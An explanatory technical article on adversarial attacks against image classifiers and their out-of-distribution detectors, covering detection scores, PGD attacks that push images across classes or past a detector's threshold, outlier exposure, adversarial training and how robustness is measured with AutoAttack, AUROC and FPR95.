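# Adversarial training against attacks on a classifier and attacks on its out-of-distribution detector

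## What do a classifier and an out-of-distribution detector do, and how can each be attacked?

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, assigns every picture it receives to one class from a fixed list, even when the picture shows something that is not on the list. The usual remedy is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which computes a number from the picture and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer or reject the picture as unfamiliar. Both the classifier and the detector make mistakes on ordinary photographs, and they make many more when someone deliberately alters a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of what the two problems have in common, that researchers have mostly studied them separately.

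An image is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source as the training data and shows one of the classes in that data. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from another source and its true class is one the classifier never learned. The class matters more than how the picture looks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier trained to recognize dogs. Slightly altering the pixels in an image of a stop sign or a mailbox doesn't change its class either.

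### One mailbox, from pixels to verdict

Suppose a car's camera feeds a classifier that knows traffic signs and nothing else, and the camera photographs a mailbox. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, use this case to show what can go wrong. The network's layers first turn the pixels $x$ into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called features and written $h(x)$. The last layer then computes one number per class, the logit:

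$$z_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

Here $w_c$ and $b_c$ are weights that the network learned for class $c$. A logit can take any value, and a larger one means more evidence for that class. The softmax function converts the $K$ logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the largest $p_c$. It has no class for "mailbox" or "none of these", so the probabilities of the traffic-sign classes must sum to 1. If the stop-sign logit is the largest, the classifier outputs "stop sign".

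The detector decides whether the system uses that answer. It computes a detection score $S(x)$, which is higher for images that look more like the training data, and accepts the image if $S(x) \ge \tau$. Engineers can set the threshold $\tau$ without any images of mailboxes. They run the detector on ID images and choose a threshold that most of them, commonly 95%, meet. At 95%, the detector is expected to reject one legitimate sign in twenty. If the mailbox scores below $\tau$, the system discards the "stop sign" answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer, and the car may brake.

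### Three detection scores

The oldest of the common scores is the largest softmax probability itself:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this maximum softmax probability (MSP) but warned against reading it as real confidence. Softmax exponentiates the logits, which magnifies small differences between them, so one class usually gets most of the probability even when the input is meaningless. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score still often works because genuine digits usually get an even higher top probability, and a threshold depends only on how the inputs rank.

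What softmax throws away is the overall size of the logits. Take a toy classifier with three signs. A stop sign gets logits of 9, 2 and 1, and the mailbox gets 5, −2 and −3. The gaps between the logits are the same in both cases, so both images come out as "stop sign" with probability 0.999, and no threshold on MSP can separate them. The energy score keeps the size:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c(x)/T}$$

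The temperature $T$ is usually 1, and the result is then a smoothed version of the largest logit: about 9.0 for the stop sign and 5.0 for the mailbox. (The energy proper is the negative of this quantity.) Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real pair of images with the same pattern. An ordinary photograph and an unfamiliar house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. They also derive the reason. With $T = 1$,

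$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c z_c(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID images, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful signal. In their tests on one classifier, switching from MSP to energy cut the share of accepted OOD images from 51% to 33%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. Later results are less favorable to energy, as the table below shows, but it remains a standard component. *TriScore* (2026) builds on it after subtracting each class's average logit, because some classes get large logits whatever the image.

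The Mahalanobis score skips the logits and works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training images through the finished network and record the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class. They also compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which describes how features vary within a class. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average, in units of that typical variation:

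$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \left[ -\left(h(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(h(x)-\mu_c\right) \right]$$

A mailbox whose features lie far from those of every sign gets a very negative score, whichever sign the last layer prefers.

None of the three scores directly measures whether an image shows a traffic sign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that such scores detect unusual features or an uncertain prediction, and an OOD image need not produce either. For example, a red mailbox with white lettering might produce features typical of a stop sign. The objection seems right in principle. In practice, the scores are useful to the extent that the network tends to respond differently to unfamiliar images, which depends a good deal on how unfamiliar they are.

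### Near and far OOD data

Benchmarks therefore split OOD test images into two groups. *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near-OOD images as those that differ from the training data in class but otherwise resemble it, and far-OOD images as those that also differ visibly in style or subject. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, defines them in much the same way. For the traffic-sign classifier, a foreign road sign with no counterpart in the training set would be near-OOD, and a photograph of a kitchen would be far-OOD. The mailbox, a painted roadside object, falls somewhere in between.

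Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. The near-OOD test sets paired with it include CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred other classes. The far-OOD test sets include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. For the much broader ImageNet collection, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to separate near from far by meaning and instead sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors, so "near" there partly means "difficult".

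Their results below are AUROCs for the three scores. AUROC is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so random guessing gives 0.5. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
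| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.619 | 0.747 |

Energy and MSP are nearly tied. The Mahalanobis score beat the best rival by a wide margin on several image sets in 2018, but its performance drops towards chance once there are a hundred classes or more. Lee and colleagues had improved the score by combining several layers of the network, but this multi-layer version did even worse in tests by Zhang and colleagues. *CORE* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to the covariance matrix, which degenerates when the features have many dimensions. In *MM++*, Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues (2026) try to repair the score by rescaling all feature vectors to the same length, joining those of several layers into one long vector and measuring a single distance on that.

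Traffic signs are an easier case. Chen and colleagues trained a network on a standard set of German signs and tested it on six sets of quite different images. With the threshold at the 95% level, plain MSP accepted only 1.1% of these images. On a CIFAR-10 network, it accepted 52%. Both figures are for unaltered images.

### Shared weights, different outputs

All three scores come out of the classifier's own network. There is no second model looking at the picture, and any change to the weights changes the class and the score together. It would be natural to conclude that protecting one protects the other. But the class depends only on which logit is largest, and each score depends on something else as well:

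- Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the class and the MSP exactly as they were and moves the energy score by that amount.
- The top probability for a stop sign can fall from 0.99 to 0.30, with the rest spread thinly over the other signs. The answer is still "stop sign", and the detector rejects it.
- Some changes in the features cancel out when the last layer multiplies them by its weights. They affect neither the logits nor the class, yet they shift the Mahalanobis score.

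The last case matters in practice. *ViM* (2022) showed that the part of the features with no effect on classification does influence OOD detection, and that features hold information that cannot be recovered from the logits. Conversely, an image can move from the correct class to a wrong one while its top probability stays at 0.99, so a detector that relies on that probability does not flag it.

### How an attack changes the image

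An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an image in order to produce a particular error. To keep the change inconspicuous, researchers cap it with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, usually the most that any single pixel value may move:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 allows each value to rise or fall by at most 8. Chen and colleagues mostly use a budget of 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

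Within the budget the attacker needs a good direction, and the network supplies one. Training relies on gradients of a loss function $L$, a number that is large when the output is wrong. An attacker with access to the weights $\theta$ can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it makes the loss grow. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats one step:

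$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left( x^{t} + \alpha\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right) \right)$$

The sign keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel value, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes within the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside it back to the edge. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The fifth step would reach 110, so the projection returns it to 108. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and all of them can change at every step, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

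PGD takes repeated steps, whereas an earlier attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for PGD as a general test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. More recently, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, describe AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as a more reliable test of a classifier than PGD.

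The attacker chooses the loss $L$. In a classifier attack, $L$ measures how badly the output fits the true label $y$, and raising it can make the classifier mistake a stop sign for, say, a speed limit sign. In a detector attack, the detection score replaces this loss. The attacker raises the score so that the detector accepts the mailbox, or lowers it so that the detector rejects a real stop sign. Both attacks can use the same procedure and budget.

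### Two training objectives

Adversarial training is the standard defence of the classifier. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted change to a labelled image that raises the classifier's loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered image with its correct label. In each round, PGD attacks the current network, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered stop signs as stop signs. PGD has to compute new perturbations each round because the previous ones targeted the network before its weights changed.

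In 2017, adversarial training produced a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 46% of images under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried with full access to the network. Many refinements have followed, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that every method that raises accuracy under attack still significantly lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Every image in the training objective comes from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}$ and has a label from the classifier's list, so the objective includes no out-of-distribution images, such as pictures of mailboxes.

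Outlier exposure brings them in, or at least brings in stand-ins for them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second set of images, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$, that belong to none of the classes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\right]$$

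The first term is the usual classification loss, which pushes the probability of the correct sign towards 1. The second term is smallest when all $K$ probabilities are equal, so it trains the network to spread its output evenly over the signs when the image is an outlier. With 43 signs, a perfectly even spread gives an MSP of about 0.02, far below any sensible threshold. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images.

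Nobody knows in advance which outliers the detector will meet, so it has to be trained on different ones. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues used a huge collection of small pictures from the web and tested on other image sets. AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978. The training outliers needed to be varied. When they tried photographs distorted with noise instead, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything new. The 2023 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which kept the outlier classes strictly apart from the test classes, confirmed most of the gain on near-OOD data, where AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.948 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.803 to 0.883 on CIFAR-100. On far-OOD data for ImageNet-200, it fell from 0.901 to 0.890.

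The second term of outlier exposure contains no inner maximum, so the network learns to be unsure only about unmodified stand-in outliers. The objective does not train it to be unsure about a mailbox image whose pixel values an attacker has changed by 8.

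## What does each attacker want, and which images does each alter?

An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign and one who wants it to brake at a mailbox alter different images and target different outputs of the network. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of perturbation. The first moves an ID image across the boundary between two classes, the second moves an ID image out of the region that the detector accepts, and the third moves an OOD image into that region.

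### The three attacks side by side

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for an image $x$. The attacker adds a permitted perturbation $\delta$ to an image, usually one that the system handles correctly, and succeeds if the altered image meets the condition in the table.

| Attack | Image altered | What the attacker optimises | Success condition | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier attack | ID image with true class $y$ (a stop sign) | raises the loss $-\log p_y(x+\delta)$ | $f(x+\delta) \ne y$ | The car reads a speed limit and drives on |
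| ID→OOD attack | ID image (a stop sign) | lowers the score $S(x+\delta)$ | $S(x+\delta) < \tau$ | The system discards a correct "stop sign" |
| OOD→ID attack | OOD image (a mailbox) | raises the score $S(x+\delta)$ | $S(x+\delta) \ge \tau$ | The system keeps a false "stop sign" and the car brakes |

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, define the two detector attacks in the same way and call them PGD-min and PGD-max, after what each does to the score. Only the classifier attack uses the true class $y$. An ID→OOD attacker doesn't need to know which sign the image shows, only that the detector should accept it. A detector attack also doesn't require the exact threshold $\tau$, because pushing the score as far as the budget allows is the best strategy for any $\tau$.

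Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe a car that slows down in fog because its detector flags fog as out-of-distribution. An OOD→ID attack would make the detector accept the fog as in-distribution, so the car would keep its speed. An ID→OOD attack on a clear road would make the car slow down or change its route needlessly. Which attack does more damage depends on what the system does after a rejection. A false rejection may only cause a delay if the car hands control to a driver, but if the car ignores whatever it rejects, rejecting a stop sign is as dangerous as misreading it.

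An attacker needs the network's weights to compute exact gradients. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker without the weights could buy or rent a car of the same model, query its classifier and train a close copy.

Chen and colleagues put both detector attacks into one error rate, which weights the two kinds of image equally:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x+\delta)<\tau\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x+\delta)\ge\tau\right]\right)$$

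Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$ is the source of the OOD test images, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, an image counts as an error if even one permitted perturbation fools the detector. With a budget of 1/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, which gives more than $10^{1465}$ variants, too many to test. An attack tries a few promising ones, so the error rate it produces is only a lower bound on the true one.

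The formula also assumes that a small perturbation never changes what an image is. An altered stop sign is still a stop sign and still ID, so rejecting it counts as an error. Rejection is arguably the better outcome if the same perturbation would have made the classifier misread the sign, but it still counts as an error because the definition doesn't include the classifier's answer.

### Reordering and flattening

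Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", and gives a photograph of a stop sign the logits (4, 1, 0). The table compares these logits with two altered versions to show how far the attackers' goals differ. The last column is the loss that a classifier attack raises.

| Logits | Class | MSP | Energy score | $-\log p_{\text{stop}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0), unaltered | stop | 0.936 | 4.07 | 0.07 |
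| (1, 4, 0), reordered | yield | 0.936 | 4.07 | 3.07 |
| (1.2, 1.0, 0.9), flattened | stop | 0.39 | 2.14 | 0.94 |

Swapping the largest logit with another changes the predicted class but not the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or the energy score, because neither score depends on which class has which logit. Flattening the logits while keeping their order lowers the MSP without changing the predicted class, and a detector with an MSP threshold of, say, 0.8 rejects the image once its MSP falls below that.

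The last column shows why a classifier attack tends towards reordering. Flattening also raises the classifier's loss, but only to $\log 3$ (about 1.10), the loss for a perfectly even output. To raise the loss further, the attacker has to make the network confident in a wrong class.

A real classifier attack can also change the detector's score. As the logits move from (4, 1, 0) to (1, 4, 0), the two largest must become equal at some point, and at (2.5, 2.5, 0) the MSP is only 0.48. A classifier attack that stops just after this point therefore lowers the MSP too. A joint attack needs both a wrong class and an accepted image, so it has to continue until the MSP is high again. The Mahalanobis score doesn't follow this pattern because it depends on the features, and a perturbation that swaps two logits can move the features closer to a class average or further away.

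If the mailbox image starts with logits (1.2, 1.0, 0.9), the detector rejects it. An OOD→ID attacker can change them to (4, 1, 0), (1, 4, 0) or (0, 1, 4), each of which gives a score of 0.936.

### A mailbox has no correct class

A classifier attack succeeds when the classifier's answer differs from the true class. If a traffic-sign classifier is given a picture of a mailbox, every answer it can give is wrong, so the condition $f(x+\delta) \ne y$ holds with or without a perturbation that changes "stop" to "yield". The attacker also cannot compute the loss $-\log p_y$, because no output of the network corresponds to $y$.

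Karunanayake and colleagues write the condition as $f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)$, which compares the classifier's answer on the altered image with its answer on the original. This version does apply to a picture of a mailbox. But changing one wrong sign to another seems harmless if the detector rejects the picture either way.

An attacker can get around the problem by choosing a target class $T$ and counting a success when $f(x+\delta) = T$, which is the approach researchers tried first. Alternatively, the attacker can ignore classes and use the fact that a mailbox is OOD, so the correct verdict is to reject it.

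### Aiming OOD images at a class

In 2018 Sitawarin and colleagues altered company logos and home-made signs until a classifier classified them as traffic signs the researchers had chosen. The optimisation included random changes of brightness, angle and size, so that the altered images would still fool the classifier once printed. They then printed the signs and drove past them with a camera on the car, and more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. Their recognition system discarded any picture whose top probability fell below a threshold, so a successful attack also had to get past what amounts to an MSP detector, although the paper doesn't treat it as one.

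Later that year, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, did without the target. They started from blurred noise and used PGD to maximise the largest log-probability over all classes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_c\, \log p_c(x+\delta)$$

This is effectively an OOD→ID attack on the MSP, though it isn't called that. The budget was 0.3 of the brightness range, almost ten times 8/255, but the size matters less when the original image is noise. Hein and colleagues had trained networks to be unsure about plain noise, but those networks still made confident predictions on altered noise close by.

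Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, gave these inputs a name, OOD adversarial examples, and tested them on dedicated OOD detectors. By their definition, the attacker starts from an OOD image and adds a perturbation with the aim of getting $f(x+\delta) = T$. One of their two losses works directly on the logits, and PGD lowers it:

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \max\left( \max_{c \ne T} z_c(x+\delta) - z_T(x+\delta),\; -\kappa \right)$$

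For the mailbox at (1.2, 1.0, 0.9), with "speed limit" as the target, the loss is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. It reaches zero when the target's logit equals the largest of the others. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops there, and because the top probability at a tie is at most one half, a detector may well reject the picture. With $\kappa = 3$ the attack continues until the target leads by 3, as in (1, 0, 4), where the MSP is 0.936. Minimizing the other loss, $-\log p_T$, keeps raising the target's probability towards 1.

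Neither loss refers to the detector. Sehwag and colleagues reasoned that neither had to, because detectors at the time accepted any image the classifier was confident about. They tested this on ODIN, a variant of the MSP that divides the logits by a large temperature and adjusts the image slightly before scoring it. With a CIFAR-10 network and the threshold at the 95% level, ODIN caught more than 78% of unaltered OOD images. It missed 81.6% of altered photographs from the internet at a budget of 8/255, and 98.7% at 16/255.

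Another detector, a classifier whose training had included synthetic outliers, did better and missed fewer than half of the altered images. Its miss rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on how much the attack could change an image. They suspected that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information. If so, the result reflects a weak attack more than a strong detector, since an attacker with no such limit could replace the mailbox with a stop sign.

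An attacker who aims for a target class also has to achieve more than an OOD→ID attacker does. If the classifier confidently labels the mailbox "yield" instead of "speed limit", the attack has fooled the detector but missed its target. In 2026, Stoica and colleagues raised ODIN's score directly, with no target class, and at 8/255 ODIN accepted 99.98% of the altered OOD images. They used a different network and different image sets, so the comparison with 2019 is rough, but the gap is in the expected direction.

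An attacker only needs to target a class if the system has no detector. Sehwag and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service. They had no access to its weights, so they estimated gradients from the probabilities it returned. They altered 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, all of which the service had rated safe. They could make the service put every image in any of the four other categories, such as "explicit" or "drugs", with about 3,000 queries on average. Submitting many such images would waste human moderators' time.

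### Aiming at the score, from both sides

In 2020 Chen and colleagues dropped the target class and attacked the detector's verdict. They also altered ID images, which to their knowledge nobody had done before in this setting. For detectors that use softmax probabilities, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick a random perturbation $\delta$ within the budget.
2. Compute a loss at $x' = x + \delta$. For an ID image, the loss is the cross-entropy between the output and an even spread over the $K$ classes. For an OOD image, it is the entropy of the output:

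$$\ell_{\text{ID}}(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x') \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{OOD}}(x') = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c(x')\log p_c(x')$$

3. Move every pixel value by one step $\xi$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and bring it back within the budget if necessary: $\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta - \xi\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x'))\right)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten updates.

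The attack lowers the loss in both cases, with opposite effects. $\ell_{\text{ID}}$ is smallest when all classes are equally likely, so lowering it flattens the output. For the stop sign above, it falls from 2.40 at logits (4, 1, 0) to 1.11 at (1.2, 1.0, 0.9), just above its minimum of $\log 3$. $\ell_{\text{OOD}}$, the entropy, is smallest when one class has all the probability, so lowering it makes the network confident. If the mailbox's logits change from (1.2, 1.0, 0.9) to (4, 1, 0), the entropy drops from 1.09 to 0.27. Neither formula contains a label, and the entropy is the same whichever class is most likely.

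The attacker minimises $\ell_{\text{ID}}$ by changing the pixels of a genuine stop sign, while outlier exposure minimises the same expression on its stand-in outliers by changing the network's weights.

Chen and colleagues set both the budget and the step to 1/255. Two steps can take a pixel value from one edge of the budget to the other, so the remaining steps let values change direction as the gradient changes. Even with this small budget, altering both the ID and the OOD images lowered the AUROC of the MSP from 0.985 to 0.733 on traffic signs and from 0.916 to 0.103 on CIFAR-10. An AUROC of 0.103 means that an altered OOD image scored higher than an altered ID image about nine times in ten. The AUROC of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.985 to 0.251.

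Attacking the Mahalanobis score requires a different loss. Chen and colleagues tested the multi-layer version, which uses logistic regression to turn the distances into a probability that the image is ID. Their attack lowers this probability for ID images and raises it for OOD images. The detector normally changes the image slightly before measuring the distances, but the attack skips this step when computing gradients.

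In general, the attacker's loss has to match how the detector computes its score. When a detector gives the network an extra class for unfamiliar images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues raise or lower the probability of that class. They warn that attacking the evenness of the output can make a Mahalanobis-type detector look more robust than it is. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found the same fault in earlier work on defences, where some researchers had tested a detector by attacking the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead ran PGD on the detection score.

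Newer scores are still vulnerable, more so when the attacker alters OOD images than when the attacker alters ID images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.260 for an entropy-based score called GEN when they lowered the scores of ID images (ID→OOD attacks), and 0.035 when they raised those of OOD images (OOD→ID attacks). They also tested PRO, a 2025 method that takes a few gradient steps to lower each image's score before comparing it with the threshold, on the theory that the scores of OOD images would fall further. Adding PRO to GEN raised the AUROC to 0.560 under ID→OOD attacks, but only to 0.105 under OOD→ID attacks.

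## How is robustness to each attack measured?

A classifier's robustness is measured as the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. Measuring a detector's robustness takes more than one number, because an attacker can alter either ID or OOD images and because the error rates depend on the threshold. In both kinds of test, an attack may fail because the defence works or because the attack was poor, and readers can't tell which from the published figure.

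### Accuracy under AutoAttack

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and that limit can be loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested more than 50 defended classifiers from 35 papers and measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

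Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all of them:

- Auto-PGD on the usual classification loss. It starts with a step of twice the budget. When progress stalls, it halves the step and goes back to the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
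- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The DLR loss is there because the usual loss can leave PGD with no direction to follow. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\left(-\log p_y\right) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{c \ne y} p_c\, \nabla_x z_c$$

Take the stop sign with logits (4, 1, 0) and multiply all the network's logits by 100. Every image keeps its class, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the probability of "yield" is now about $10^{-130}$, which a computer working with ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero, and $p_y$ rounds to 1. Every term of the gradient vanishes, PGD stays where it started, and the test reports a robust classifier. Croce and Hein found a published defence with almost this problem, and simply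 dividing its logits by a constant gave a much more accurate assessment. The DLR loss is immune to such scaling:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{c \ne y} z_c}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

$z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The stop sign has a DLR of −0.75 with or without the factor of 100, and the value turns positive only when the predicted class changes.

AutoAttack soon became the standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that listed the AutoAttack accuracy of more than 120 defences next to the best known figure for each. Papers from 2025 still use AutoAttack.

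AutoAttack can't be applied to detectors without changes. It succeeds when the predicted class changes, and its DLR loss compares at least three logits, whereas a detector produces a single score. When a paper on OOD detection reports results "under AutoAttack", the reader has to find out which output the attack targeted. Lyons Keenan and colleagues evaluate the classifier and detector separately, using AutoAttack on the classifier and PGD on the detection score.

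### Two metrics in four conditions

Tests of a detector usually cover four conditions: no attack, altered ID images, altered OOD images, and both altered. In each condition, researchers compute the AUROC, the false positive rate, or both.

On a finite test set, the AUROC is the share of ID–OOD pairs in which the ID image has the higher score, counting ties as half. Suppose the test set has three traffic signs and three OOD images, making nine pairs, and an attack can move any score by 0.25.

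| Images altered | ID scores | OOD scores | Pairs with the ID image higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.72, 0.42, 0.28 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| ID | 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 | 0.72, 0.42, 0.28 | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |
| OOD | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.97, 0.67, 0.53 | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 | 0.97, 0.67, 0.53 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 |

The AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives little information about how a given detector would behave in a car. The false positive rate at 95% (FPR95) is closer to how a detector is used in practice. It is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts at the 95% threshold.

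The two can give quite different impressions. The figures below come from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and an attack budget of 8/255. Outlier exposure has no defence against attacks, while their method, HALO, trains against attacks on both ID and OOD images.

| Images altered | Outlier exposure: AUROC | Outlier exposure: FPR95 | HALO: AUROC | HALO: FPR95 |
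|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.906 | 36.9% | 0.834 | 57.3% |
| ID | 0.004 | 100% | 0.669 | 72.9% |
| OOD | 0.002 | 100% | 0.675 | 73.2% |
| Both | 0.000 | 100% | 0.489 | 84.0% |

One detector with a fairly high AUROC of 0.834 still accepts more than half of out-of-distribution images without an attack. Similarly, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) report in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that when they raised the budget of a PGD attack to 16/255, their detector's FPR95 doubled while its AUROC fell by only 6.72%.

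In the row for altered ID images, the FPR95 of outlier exposure rises from 36.9% to 100%, although the network and the OOD images are the same as in the row above. Only the threshold can have changed, so it must have been set using the altered ID images. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.60 accepts all three signs and one OOD image before the attack. After the attack on the signs, the threshold has to drop to 0.35 to accept all three, and it then accepts two OOD images. A deployed detector would more likely keep its threshold of 0.60. It would still accept one OOD image but would now reject two of the three signs, and neither metric measures that error directly.

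### Below chance, and the doubled budget

*SG-OIF* (2025), which uses the same pairwise definition to judge how well a method finds noisy training images, gives the range of the AUROC as 0.5 to 1. That range is reasonable when there is no attack, but an attacker can push the AUROC down to 0 by reversing the order of the two groups. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that a detector that flags every input as OOD would get 0.5 in all four conditions, better than many of the methods they tested on CIFAR-100.

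Reversing the detector's verdicts wouldn't help. In the toy example, it would raise 2/9 to 7/9 against this attack but lower 8/9 to 1/9 on unaltered images. An attacker who knew about the reversal would also push the scores the other way.

The two-sided test is much harsher than either one-sided test because the AUROC depends only on the gap between two scores. If a sign scores 0.80 and a mailbox scores 0.42, the gap is 0.38. Lowering the sign's score or raising the mailbox's by 0.25 leaves the sign higher. Doing both makes the mailbox higher, just as moving one score by 0.50 would. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore write that a two-sided attack in effect doubles the budget, although it changes no single image by more than a one-sided attack does.

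In their own results, the rule holds almost exactly for an adversarially trained network with a detector called OpenMax. Altering both sides at 4/255 gave an AUROC of 0.633, while altering one side at 8/255 gave 0.613 for ID images and 0.648 for OOD images. The rule fails badly for an undefended vision transformer with the MSP as its score. The one-sided attacks at 8/255 gave 0.448 and 0.172, while the two-sided attack at half the budget gave 0.013. The likely reason is that the MSP cannot go above 1 or below $1/K$. Once a one-sided attack has pushed the scores on its side to their limit, more budget has no effect, and the scores on the other side remain unchanged.

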